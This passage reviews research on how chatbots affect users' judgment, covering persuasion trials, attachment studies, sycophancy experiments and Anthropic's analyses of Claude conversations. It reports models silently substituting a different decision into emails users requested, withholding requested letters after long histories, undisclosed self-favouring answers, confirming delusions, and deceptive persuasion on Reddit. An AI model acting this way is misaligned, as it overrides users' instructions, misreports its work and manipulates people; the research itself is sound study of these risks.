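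Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI cannot change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many described its position as fixed or said that it could not really hold an opinion, so they saw little point in trying to convince it. But objecting can also help the person who objects. When she has to explain why she disagrees, she may discover that her reasons are better than she thought, or notice what the other side has left out. If she stays silent, the chatbot influences her more, even though its arguments are no better.

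The belief is also often wrong. A chatbot told to defend a position may hold to it, but ordinary chatbots tend to give way too easily, which is part of sycophancy. Users may be holding back objections that would have changed the answer.

This effect could also partly explain what happened when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down. Participants rated the slowed version 7.5 points more human-like, so they may have argued with it more. Long, rapid messages may also give people less chance to think of objections. If either explanation is right, some of the full-speed AI's lead came from weaker resistance as well as from the information it supplied.

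### Paid listeners and assigned goals

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were generally paid. In daily life, people can close the window after one message if they dislike a chatbot's argument, and few would spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the experimental conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and evidence of mass persuasion by AI in daily life is still missing. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a sister or a family doctor might do much better than a debating champion because the listener already trusts them.

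The researchers also chose the AI's goals, so the experiments show what a company or campaign could do with a few lines of instructions, though not how often this happens. But a model may favour one side without such instructions, even if nobody intends it to. Truthful AI, a research group, found that when users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned a possible investment in an AI company, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. The models mostly did not disclose that the company had influenced their answers.

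Most of the outcomes were measured immediately after a single conversation. The main exception is a September 2026 survey in which Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 people who returned from the three policy experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. Most of the AI's influence on opinion therefore faded, but it might not have time to fade between conversations when people talk to the same chatbot every day.

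## Experiments over repeated use: attachment, agreement and reliance

An experiment with a single conversation can show that a chatbot changes an opinion or a choice, but not whether it changes how someone lives from week to week. With repeated use, the chatbot's model of the user can grow, and the user forms habits, such as asking the chatbot about a quarrel before calling a friend. First reactions may not predict these habits well. Psychologists distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. To find out whether chatbots can have a similar effect, researchers have to question the same people many times.

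### Liking less and wanting more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The institute had 2,028 adults in the UK talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers used steering to make five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, which differed in how far they tried to form a relationship with the user. They ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to one that joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of its own and took a personal interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and gave half the chatbots summaries of their earlier conversations with the same person.

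This table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones:

| Rating from 0 to 100 | Average lead of the relationship-seeking versions | Trend over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) | No clear change in the lead |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose with all versions, faster with relationship-seeking ones |
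| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 | Fell with all versions, faster with relationship-seeking ones |

People who used the relationship-seeking versions found them less engaging as the weeks passed, but became sadder about stopping. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly reflect the end of a daily routine. But that routine ended for every group, which cannot easily explain why sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

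When the study ended, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately relationship-seeking version, though the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ significantly overall. People who had used a relationship-seeking version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future.

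Kirk and colleagues then looked at each person's ratings over time. The largest group, 45%, came to like and want the chatbot more. Another 23% wanted it more while liking it less. The researchers treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependency, but it is a trend in ratings, not a diagnosis of addiction. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person falls into this group. When the conversations are also about personal matters instead of politics, the estimate is one more for every 11.

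The fading appeal matters for training because companies often collect ratings after short, separate conversations. A company that relied on first-day ratings would see relationship-seeking chatbots lead by 11 points, nearly three times their lead by the twentieth session. This is a practical case of Carroll and colleagues' question about which version of the user should count. Appeal and attachment both peaked with moderately relationship-seeking chatbots, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

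The month of conversations did little to improve wellbeing. The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood slightly straight after a conversation, but this effect shrank over time. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social ties). People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

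A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation. Compared with them, the people who discussed policy for a month seemed to gain in emotional health, while those who discussed personal matters stayed about the same. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is weaker. It suggests that the personal conversations did not help, rather than that they caused harm.

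Participants easily noticed when a chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this had no clear effect on liking or wellbeing. Memory moved ratings of the chatbot only 3 points from "tool" towards "friend", whereas a relationship-seeking manner moved them 14 points. That manner also made chatbots without memory seem to remember more, so people can feel that a chatbot knows them when it has stored nothing about them.

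The trial measured people's feelings, their wishes and one small choice, whether to say goodbye. It does not show whether people approved of their attachment or would have struggled to stop, so any loss of autonomy is an inference. The trial also found that after a month with a relationship-seeking version, people's answers were about 5 points more favourable to the idea that AI systems really are conscious, though most still doubted it. A single conversation did not have this effect.

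### Heavy use and loneliness

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

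Neither the mode nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in.

The trial does not show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Suppose one participant has just moved to a new city, knows nobody and talks to the chatbot for an hour every evening, while another has a busy social life and sends a few messages a day. At the end of the month, the first will be lonelier and will have used the chatbot more, even if it had no effect on him. But those evenings may also have kept him from meeting his neighbours. Usage records have the same problem. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to talk for longer or shorter periods. They would also need a group with no chatbot, since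 everyone in this trial had one.

The trial's measures of dependence and problematic use are closer to measuring whether people control their own use than Kirk and colleagues' ratings are. But they may miss part of what users mean by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that current scales of AI dependence did not match participants' own reports of being dependent.

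Google DeepMind's five-day trial of relationship advice also suggests that repeated use matters more than the user model. Akbulut and colleagues report that participants felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful, and that these ratings rose about as fast with personalisation as without it. This trial had no group without a chatbot either, so some of the increase may come from answering the same questions five times.

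The number of personal details in participants' messages rose in every group, but it rose faster when the chatbot was personalised with summaries of earlier conversations. Those participants did not report disclosing more than the others. The difference in the rate of increase was small and came from an exploratory analysis. If it holds up, a chatbot's memory may encourage people to reveal more, which gives the chatbot more to remember, and people's own reports would not show this.

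### Acting on a chatbot's advice

Attachment to a chatbot matters more for autonomy if people follow its advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports another trial from the UK AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Each person had only one conversation, but the researchers questioned people again two to three weeks later.

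By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People did not seem much more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following advice that another model had rated high-stakes, based on how serious, time-consuming and hard to reverse it was. The researchers had added a filter to block harmful replies, which would otherwise have reached about 1% of participants.

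The 75.6% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because it would include someone who already meant to see a doctor and heard the chatbot agree. It also depends on people's memory and honesty. But people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that the chatbot did more than confirm existing plans.

Following advice about a personal problem brought no special benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice about their problem reported better wellbeing than those who did not, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

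Giving some of the chatbots personal information, including the user's answers to questions about the problem, raised the share of users who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. In the DeepMind trial, by contrast, people were at first less inclined to take a personalised chatbot's advice. The difference may come from the kind of information, since details about a career problem are more useful for career advice than a general profile. Luettgau and colleagues also measured what people reported doing, while the DeepMind trial measured what they were inclined to do.

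These reports of action bear on autonomy more directly than ratings of trust do, but they do not show whether the actions fitted people's values or whether people weighed the advice before taking it. Akbulut and colleagues ran a small test of uncritical acceptance. After the fifth day, participants chose among an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. They believed that part of their bonus depended on choosing plausible ones. Personalisation did not lead them to accept more of the impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, which is not a sign of poor judgment.

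### How users make chatbots more agreeable

Over repeated use, users also influence the chatbot. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, presented at the CHI conference in 2026, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 38 American students a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent it an average of 90 requests each, about whatever they would normally ask. The researchers then gave this history to several models and tested whether it changed the models' answers.

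One test used requests for personal advice in which the person asking might be at fault. A model counted as sycophantic if it did not point out any wrongdoing. Adding a short profile drawn from a student's conversation history, as a memory feature might, raised sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the full conversations raised it by 25%, while the profile made no significant difference. Neither the profile nor the conversations significantly changed sycophancy in GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, so memory does not necessarily make a chatbot more agreeable.

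In some models, part of the increase may come simply from the length of the conversation. Invented conversations that contained no information about the student also made Llama 4 Scout 15% more sycophantic and Gemini 9% more.

The result of the second test does seem to depend on the user model. Students rated how far a model's explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Their history made the explanations lean more towards their views only when the model could infer their politics from it. In those cases, the rating rose by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, although the students had not asked for slanted explanations.

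Jain and colleagues measured the models' answers but not their effects on people, so the study has no measure of autonomy. It shows that users can unintentionally change the advice they receive. Whether this matters depends on how people respond to the extra agreement.

### What agreement does to the user

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), later published in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict with people who received less flattering advice. The sycophantic advice left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to use it again. According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), the researchers found that chatbots tended to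 go along with users even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour.

The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, which might explain the effect. If a man tells a chatbot that his brother ruined a family dinner, and it discusses only the man's hurt feelings, he has no new reason to wonder what the evening was like for his brother. He still makes his own decision, but on one-sided information. Cheng and colleagues measured people's certainty and intentions after a conversation, so any claim that people later failed to make peace or kept returning to the chatbot is an inference from those answers.

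*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

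At the end of the experiment, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people. They were no less intellectually humble and felt no more certain of their views than the neutral group.

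The lower satisfaction seems to come from comparing the chatbot with other people. Participants felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot but only 0.13 with the sycophantic one. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. They may therefore never raise it with a friend who might have disagreed with them.

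The chatbots in the three-week study had no memory of earlier conversations, yet people felt more and more understood. As in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the chatbot's manner could create this feeling without a lasting user model. Memory might strengthen the feeling, particularly if it also makes a chatbot more agreeable, but the study did not test that.

In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's style respects their wishes at that moment, but they may not foresee how that style will affect their other relationships.

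The researchers measured preferences and satisfaction over three weeks, which is more than most studies of sycophancy have done. They did not find that people withdrew from friends. The suggestion that chatbots might eventually replace some friendships is an extrapolation from a change in where people say they would turn for advice.

### When the user changes direction

A chatbot that has a long history with a user can also resist the user's requests. Suppose the woman from the job example spends ten evenings preparing to resign with a chatbot's help, then decides to stay and asks it to write a letter to her manager withdrawing her notice. The chatbot could write the letter, or it could ask what has changed. It could also write a letter that only asks to postpone her leaving date, and present it as the one she asked for.

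*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) uses the term "relational schema" for an assistant's understanding of a user and of how it should help them, built up over their past exchanges. Relational schema lock-in occurs when the assistant lets this understanding override the user's current instruction without permission. This differs from sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user says now. Lock-in resembles Carroll and colleagues' example of a system that serves a person's original preferences after those preferences have changed.

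Yang first tested six models in a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee named Alex. The conversation supported that decision in some versions and moved towards regret in others. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason, for example by defending the removal and then asking for an email offering Alex the job back. In a second scenario, a founder discussed taking a company public, then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board about the decision.

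| Model | Message about Alex written (of 45) | Email to the board: as asked | Different decision substituted | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 0 | 13 | 2 |

Without the earlier conversation, the five models Yang could retest wrote the message about Alex every time, so the history caused the resistance. Claude mostly asked the executive to explain or reconsider before it would write anything. A human assistant who had just spent an hour discussing the opposite decision might do the same, and a user who had acted on impulse might be grateful. The substituted emails are harder to defend, because they told the board that the company was pausing or delaying its plans when the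 founder had decided to drop them. Even in the first scenario, 36% of the messages the models did write contained unrequested changes, such as added apologies.

Yang then tested how people respond. In an imaginary investment task, 360 people in the United States worked with an assistant on a letter supporting a startup, and later told it to write a second letter cancelling their investment. The assistant's replies came from a fixed script. For some participants, it wrote the cancellation letter. For others, it first questioned the decision or asked whether they wanted its opinion. For the last group, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and showed the full text on the screen without marking the change.

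When the assistant wrote the correct letter, 88% of participants sent it. When it questioned the decision or offered an opinion first, 47% to 61% sent a letter, but every letter sent was a cancellation. When it substituted the suspension letter, 75% of participants sent the wrong letter and 12% sent a cancellation, for a total of 87%. A company that checked only whether users completed the task would see almost no difference between an assistant that wrote the correct letter and one that substituted the wrong one.

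It is less clear how many people the substitution deceived. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment, and 11 said they still wanted to cancel it. Some of the 34 may have read the letter and decided they preferred suspension. Even when the assistant did exactly as they asked, 43% of participants later said they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it, perhaps because they cared little about a decision the scenario had given them.

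This experiment measured one part of autonomy directly, by comparing what people had told the assistant to do with what they then did. We can only infer whether they noticed the change before sending the letter, or would have endorsed it on reflection. The history was also only a few minutes old, and the money was imaginary. Questioning people's decisions reduced sending about as much whether or not the assistant mentioned their earlier reasons, so the experiment provides no evidence that knowing the user made the assistant's resistance more effective.

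Participants noticed when the assistant questioned them. But those who received the substituted letter rated the assistant no more likely to question their decision or try to change their minds than participants whose assistant had followed instructions did.

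## Records of real use: how often chatbots displace users' judgment

In the experiments on repeated use, researchers chose the chatbot and often the topic, whereas company records cover conversations that people chose to start about their own partners, jobs and illnesses. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that the chatbot's judgment was replacing the user's.

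### Three ways to lose one's own judgment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead him to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might give him accurate facts but press him, without his noticing, to rank economic needs above the environment, contrary to his own values. Or he might understand the facts and know his own view, but be short of time and ask the chatbot to write his comment to the planners. If the comment misstates his position, whether he is for or against the development, his action does not express his values.

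Situational empowerment differs from power in general because it depends on whether people understand their position and act on their own values, so a prisoner can have it while a deceived millionaire lacks it. Losing a skill does not by itself reduce it. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this sense. Following advice does not reduce it either, unless the advice leads to false beliefs or to choices at odds with the person's values.

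Transcripts seldom show what users value, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the chance that a conversation of a given kind would disempower someone. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about her own health, which creates the potential, but the patient is disempowered only if the doctor acts against what she would consider her interests. The researchers call disempowerment "actualised" when the conversation contains signs of it, such as the user's regret at having sent a message the chatbot wrote.

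The measure also covers false beliefs that users bring with them. If a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him and it agrees, the conversation counts as having severe potential to distort his beliefs, even though he already held the belief. A high rating therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot changed anyone's mind.

### Classifying conversations without reading them

AI models, not the researchers, read the users' conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a lightweight model, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential and wrote short descriptions of what had happened. Software grouped these descriptions by similarity, and a model summarised each group without identifying anyone.

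The researchers checked the ratings against human ratings of a test set, and more than 95% fell within one level of the human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening step dropped slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

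A small error rate also matters more when the thing being counted is rare. Opus rated about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If it had wrongly given that rating to one conversation in every 3,000, 500 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise.

The group summaries need even more caution. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which gives guidance to outside researchers using the same tool, explains that the summaries tend to emphasise the most worrying conversations in a group, and that a model asked to find a problem will usually find one. Sharma and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by rating the conversations before grouping them, but their summaries are still better evidence that a pattern exists than of how common or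 serious it is.

### How often it happens

Anthropic's own account of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What Opus rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability of the user | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

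Handing over actions is the most common of the three kinds of potential at the mild and moderate levels, but the least common at the severe level. Many people ask a chatbot what to do about one important matter, but few ask it to run several parts of their lives.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale of these rates with a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. The estimate assumes that every chatbot resembles Claude, though the researchers expect rates to differ a good deal between companies. It also counts conversations rather than people, so someone who discusses the same theory about his neighbours every evening is counted thirty times a month.

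Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer. Opus found that users had taken on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and had acted against their values in 0.018% (about 270). It found no cases of actual disempowerment involving value judgments. These are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets a message a week later has no reason to tell the chatbot. Someone whose values have shifted may never regret it, so finding no cases is almost no evidence that such shifts are rare.

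The potential was most common in conversations about personal topics. The paper reports moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, though the chart in Anthropic's account shows about 9.5%. The paper gives roughly 5% each for health and for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. An average over all conversations is therefore weighted heavily toward software development, and is a poor estimate of the risk for someone who wants advice about a marriage.

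### What users asked for

Where beliefs were at risk, the chatbot tended to confirm what the user already suspected or to give exact answers to questions nobody could answer exactly. It seldom invented falsehoods. In one group of severe cases, users described technical glitches and workplace encounters as evidence of organised surveillance, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Users treated each reply as further proof, and most conversations of this kind escalated.

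The beliefs most often at stake were about what other people were thinking. When a woman asks whether her boyfriend loves her, the chatbot has only her side of the story. A more detailed user model would not help much, because the missing information is about him.

Where users' value judgments were at risk, Claude commonly judged people's characters, calling partners toxic or narcissistic, and told users what they deserved or whom to leave. Where their actions were at risk, it most often wrote complete scripts. In one group, users had it write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some later told Claude they had sent such a message and immediately regretted it because it did not sound like them.

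Users had usually asked for all this with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?", and few pushed back. Anthropic concludes that people gave up their judgment voluntarily and Claude complied. The conversations seem to fit that description, though the company has some interest in putting it that way.

The study does not show whether Claude's picture of its users contributed, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and did not compare chats with and without memory. They suggest that a chatbot that remembered a person's values might distort them less, for instance by pointing out that a drafted message does not sound like that person. But Jain and colleagues found that a stored profile made some models more agreeable, which suggests that memory could instead increase the distortion.

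### Conditions that go with higher risk

Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely but don't count as disempowerment themselves. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was the most common, at about one conversation in 300. Severe attachment to the chatbot appeared in about one in 1,200, severe dependence in one in 2,500, and severe "authority projection", in which the user treats the chatbot as a master or a guru, in one in 3,900. The rates of potential and actual disempowerment mostly rose with the severity of each factor. Attachment and authority projection were most strongly linked to signs of actual disempowerment.

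The same model rated the factors and the outcomes from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could have raised all the scores together. Some of the authority ratings were also wrong. Opus flagged some conversations in which the user claimed authority over Claude, demanding to be called "Master", instead of treating Claude as the authority.

Even if the links are real, they do not imply that the chatbot made anyone vulnerable. Most of the highly dependent users had some human support, though about a quarter had none they could rely on. Sharma and colleagues argue that safety should come before empowerment when a person is in immediate danger.

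### Companion apps

Some users had built lasting romantic relationships with Claude. They had anniversary dates and used "memory files" to restore the partner's personality in each new chat. The users, not the company, kept the records that let these relationships continue.

Companion apps may behave differently from general assistants, but the evidence about them is harder to turn into rates. Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others that found six classes of harmful behaviour by the companion app Replika in conversation excerpts that people had shared on Reddit. People tend to share what moved or appalled them, so these excerpts can show which kinds of behaviour occur but not how often. Sharma and colleagues also cite a study of the most popular posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Several members had first used the chatbot for practical tasks and had drifted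 into a relationship without meaning to.

### Why users approved

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions. Users who had actually taken on distorted beliefs also gave above-average ratings, which suggests that they had not noticed the distortion. Ratings were well below average where there were signs of actual harm to value judgments or actions, but this partly follows from the method, because regret was one of the signs Opus used to identify such harm.

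A thumbs up applies to the whole conversation, and nobody can know how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. Users may also give high ratings because they want to defer. A man worn out by a custody dispute may be glad to have the chatbot write to his ex-wife's lawyer, and may still be glad a year later. Sharma and colleagues accept this possibility, and under their definition his deference harms him only if the letter departs from what he values.

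The simulations showed what training on users' approval can teach a chatbot, but companies do not usually train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They often use a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. To find out which answers such a model rates highly, the researchers wrote 360 invented prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best answer from samples of different sizes.

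Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of the answers to a prompt make a judgment the user should make herself. A preference model whose choices were unaffected by this would pick such an answer 40% of the time, however many answers it could choose from. A model that always avoided such answers would pick one only when it had no alternative, which would happen about 3% of the time with four answers (0.4⁴). The real preference model behaved much more like the first. It sometimes favoured the disempowering answer, but giving it more answers to choose from did not substantially change how often it picked one.

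This is milder than the thumbs ratings would suggest, but it means ordinary training may do little to remove the problem. The prompts were not typical of real use, and the grading model was inconsistent, sometimes passing one piece of advice and failing another only because the first ended with a phrase such as "but you know best".

### A rise during 2025

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential to displace users' judgment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share rose partly because people talked more about risky topics, but it also rose within those topics.

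The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it continued over several months, and a change of model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Anthropic also reports that its newer models have been less sycophantic. Users may have become more comfortable discussing their troubles with a chatbot, or more willing to take its advice.

The increase may also reflect only a change in who gave feedback. Suppose that 1,000 people rate their conversations in a month, that 30 of these conversations are disempowering, and that 400 of the ratings are complaints about simple errors. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, only 700 ratings remain, and the disempowering share rises from 3% to 4.3% even though the number of disempowering conversations stays the same. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, and Anthropic keeps ordinary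 conversations for too short a time to check the trend against them.

### Delegation in 250,000 conversations

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that three outside groups had designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The company could review the results for privacy, confidential information, misuse risks and accuracy, but had no other say in the findings. The research organisation METR is estimating how much time coding agents save, and an Oxford laboratory is studying how people feel while using Claude. A Stanford group studied delegation.

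*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rated the stakes of tasks in 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, based on whether a mistake could be undone, who would see it and how much damage it could do. Of the conversations that could be rated, 44% were "consequential", because they affected other people or would be hard to reverse, and another 12% were "high stakes". Together these make up about 37% of all conversations, since about a third contained no task to rate. Anthropic's summary says "over half of conversations", which is true only of those that could be rated. Legal and financial questions had the highest stakes.

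People seemed to take more care as the stakes rose. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of users who took Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. The human led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. Claude did most or all of the work in 18% of conversations overall, but in 59% of those where the task was to make a slide presentation.

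These results are partly reassuring. Shao and colleagues checked each of their questions on only ten public conversations. Claude's answers at first matched theirs 56% of the time, and they reworded the questions until all the answers matched. Because they used the same ten conversations to correct the questions and to test them, the final agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on the other quarter of a million conversations. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well on the public conversations gave misleading categories on conversations with Claude.

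A user can lead the work without making the judgments that decide its outcome. The user who asked for a romantic script and sent it could count as leading, because she set the task. Anthropic found a similar division in its programming tool, Claude Code, where people make about 70% of the decisions about what to build but only 20% of those about how to build it. In many programs, the details of how they are built matter little to the user, but in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment, choices about how to do the work strongly predicted the experts' final recommendation. In another analysis, Anthropic found that users who had Claude produce something, such as a document or code, gave it more direction but evaluated the result less.

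### Strong persuaders with little visible effect

None of these records measures persuasion on public questions, where experiments have found the largest effects. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than champion debaters. Researchers who had chatbots talk to voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland found the chatbots more effective than campaign advertisements. In the autumn of 2026, three writers asked why elections and online debates do not show the effects that such persuasive chatbots might be expected to have.

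*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's persuasive effect is missing in real use. Campaigns in the American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, but they lost heavily and did worse than the polls had predicted. A few campaigns tried chatbots that texted with voters, and in one campaign only 1.7% of the voters replied. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five operations. None had reached a substantial real audience, and some of the operators were replying to their own posts.

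The advertising figures are weak evidence about chatbots, because the advertisements involved no conversation and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the money. The text messages resemble the experiments much more closely, and they suggest an explanation. Out of 100,000 voters, 1,700 would reply, and by the campaign's account 10% to 20% of those, or 170 to 340 people, would keep talking for an hour or more. If the chatbot changed the votes of one in ten of them, which would be a remarkable success, the campaign would gain 17 to 34 votes.

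In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Tadepalli and Simon (2026) both think getting people's attention is the main obstacle to persuasion. Study participants have already agreed to listen, but a canvasser must first get people to listen. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, adds that settled views are harder still to change. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating a chatbot's messages costs almost nothing, so most of the chatbot figure is presumably the cost of reaching people.

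Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, goes further. Linch trusts the lack of visible effects more than the experiments, and guesses that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. This guess partly depends on defining persuasion broadly to include attracting attention, building relationships and deceiving people, so a system that wins every debate may rank below a decent salesman if nobody chooses to talk to it.

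Linch also gives the best counterexample, an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts were more persuasive than 98% of the human users, while the model ranked at only about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test of similar arguments. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Laboratory studies with honest chatbots may therefore understate what an unscrupulous persuader could do. But the result is also consistent with the attention explanation, because the people posting opinions had already asked to hear the other side.

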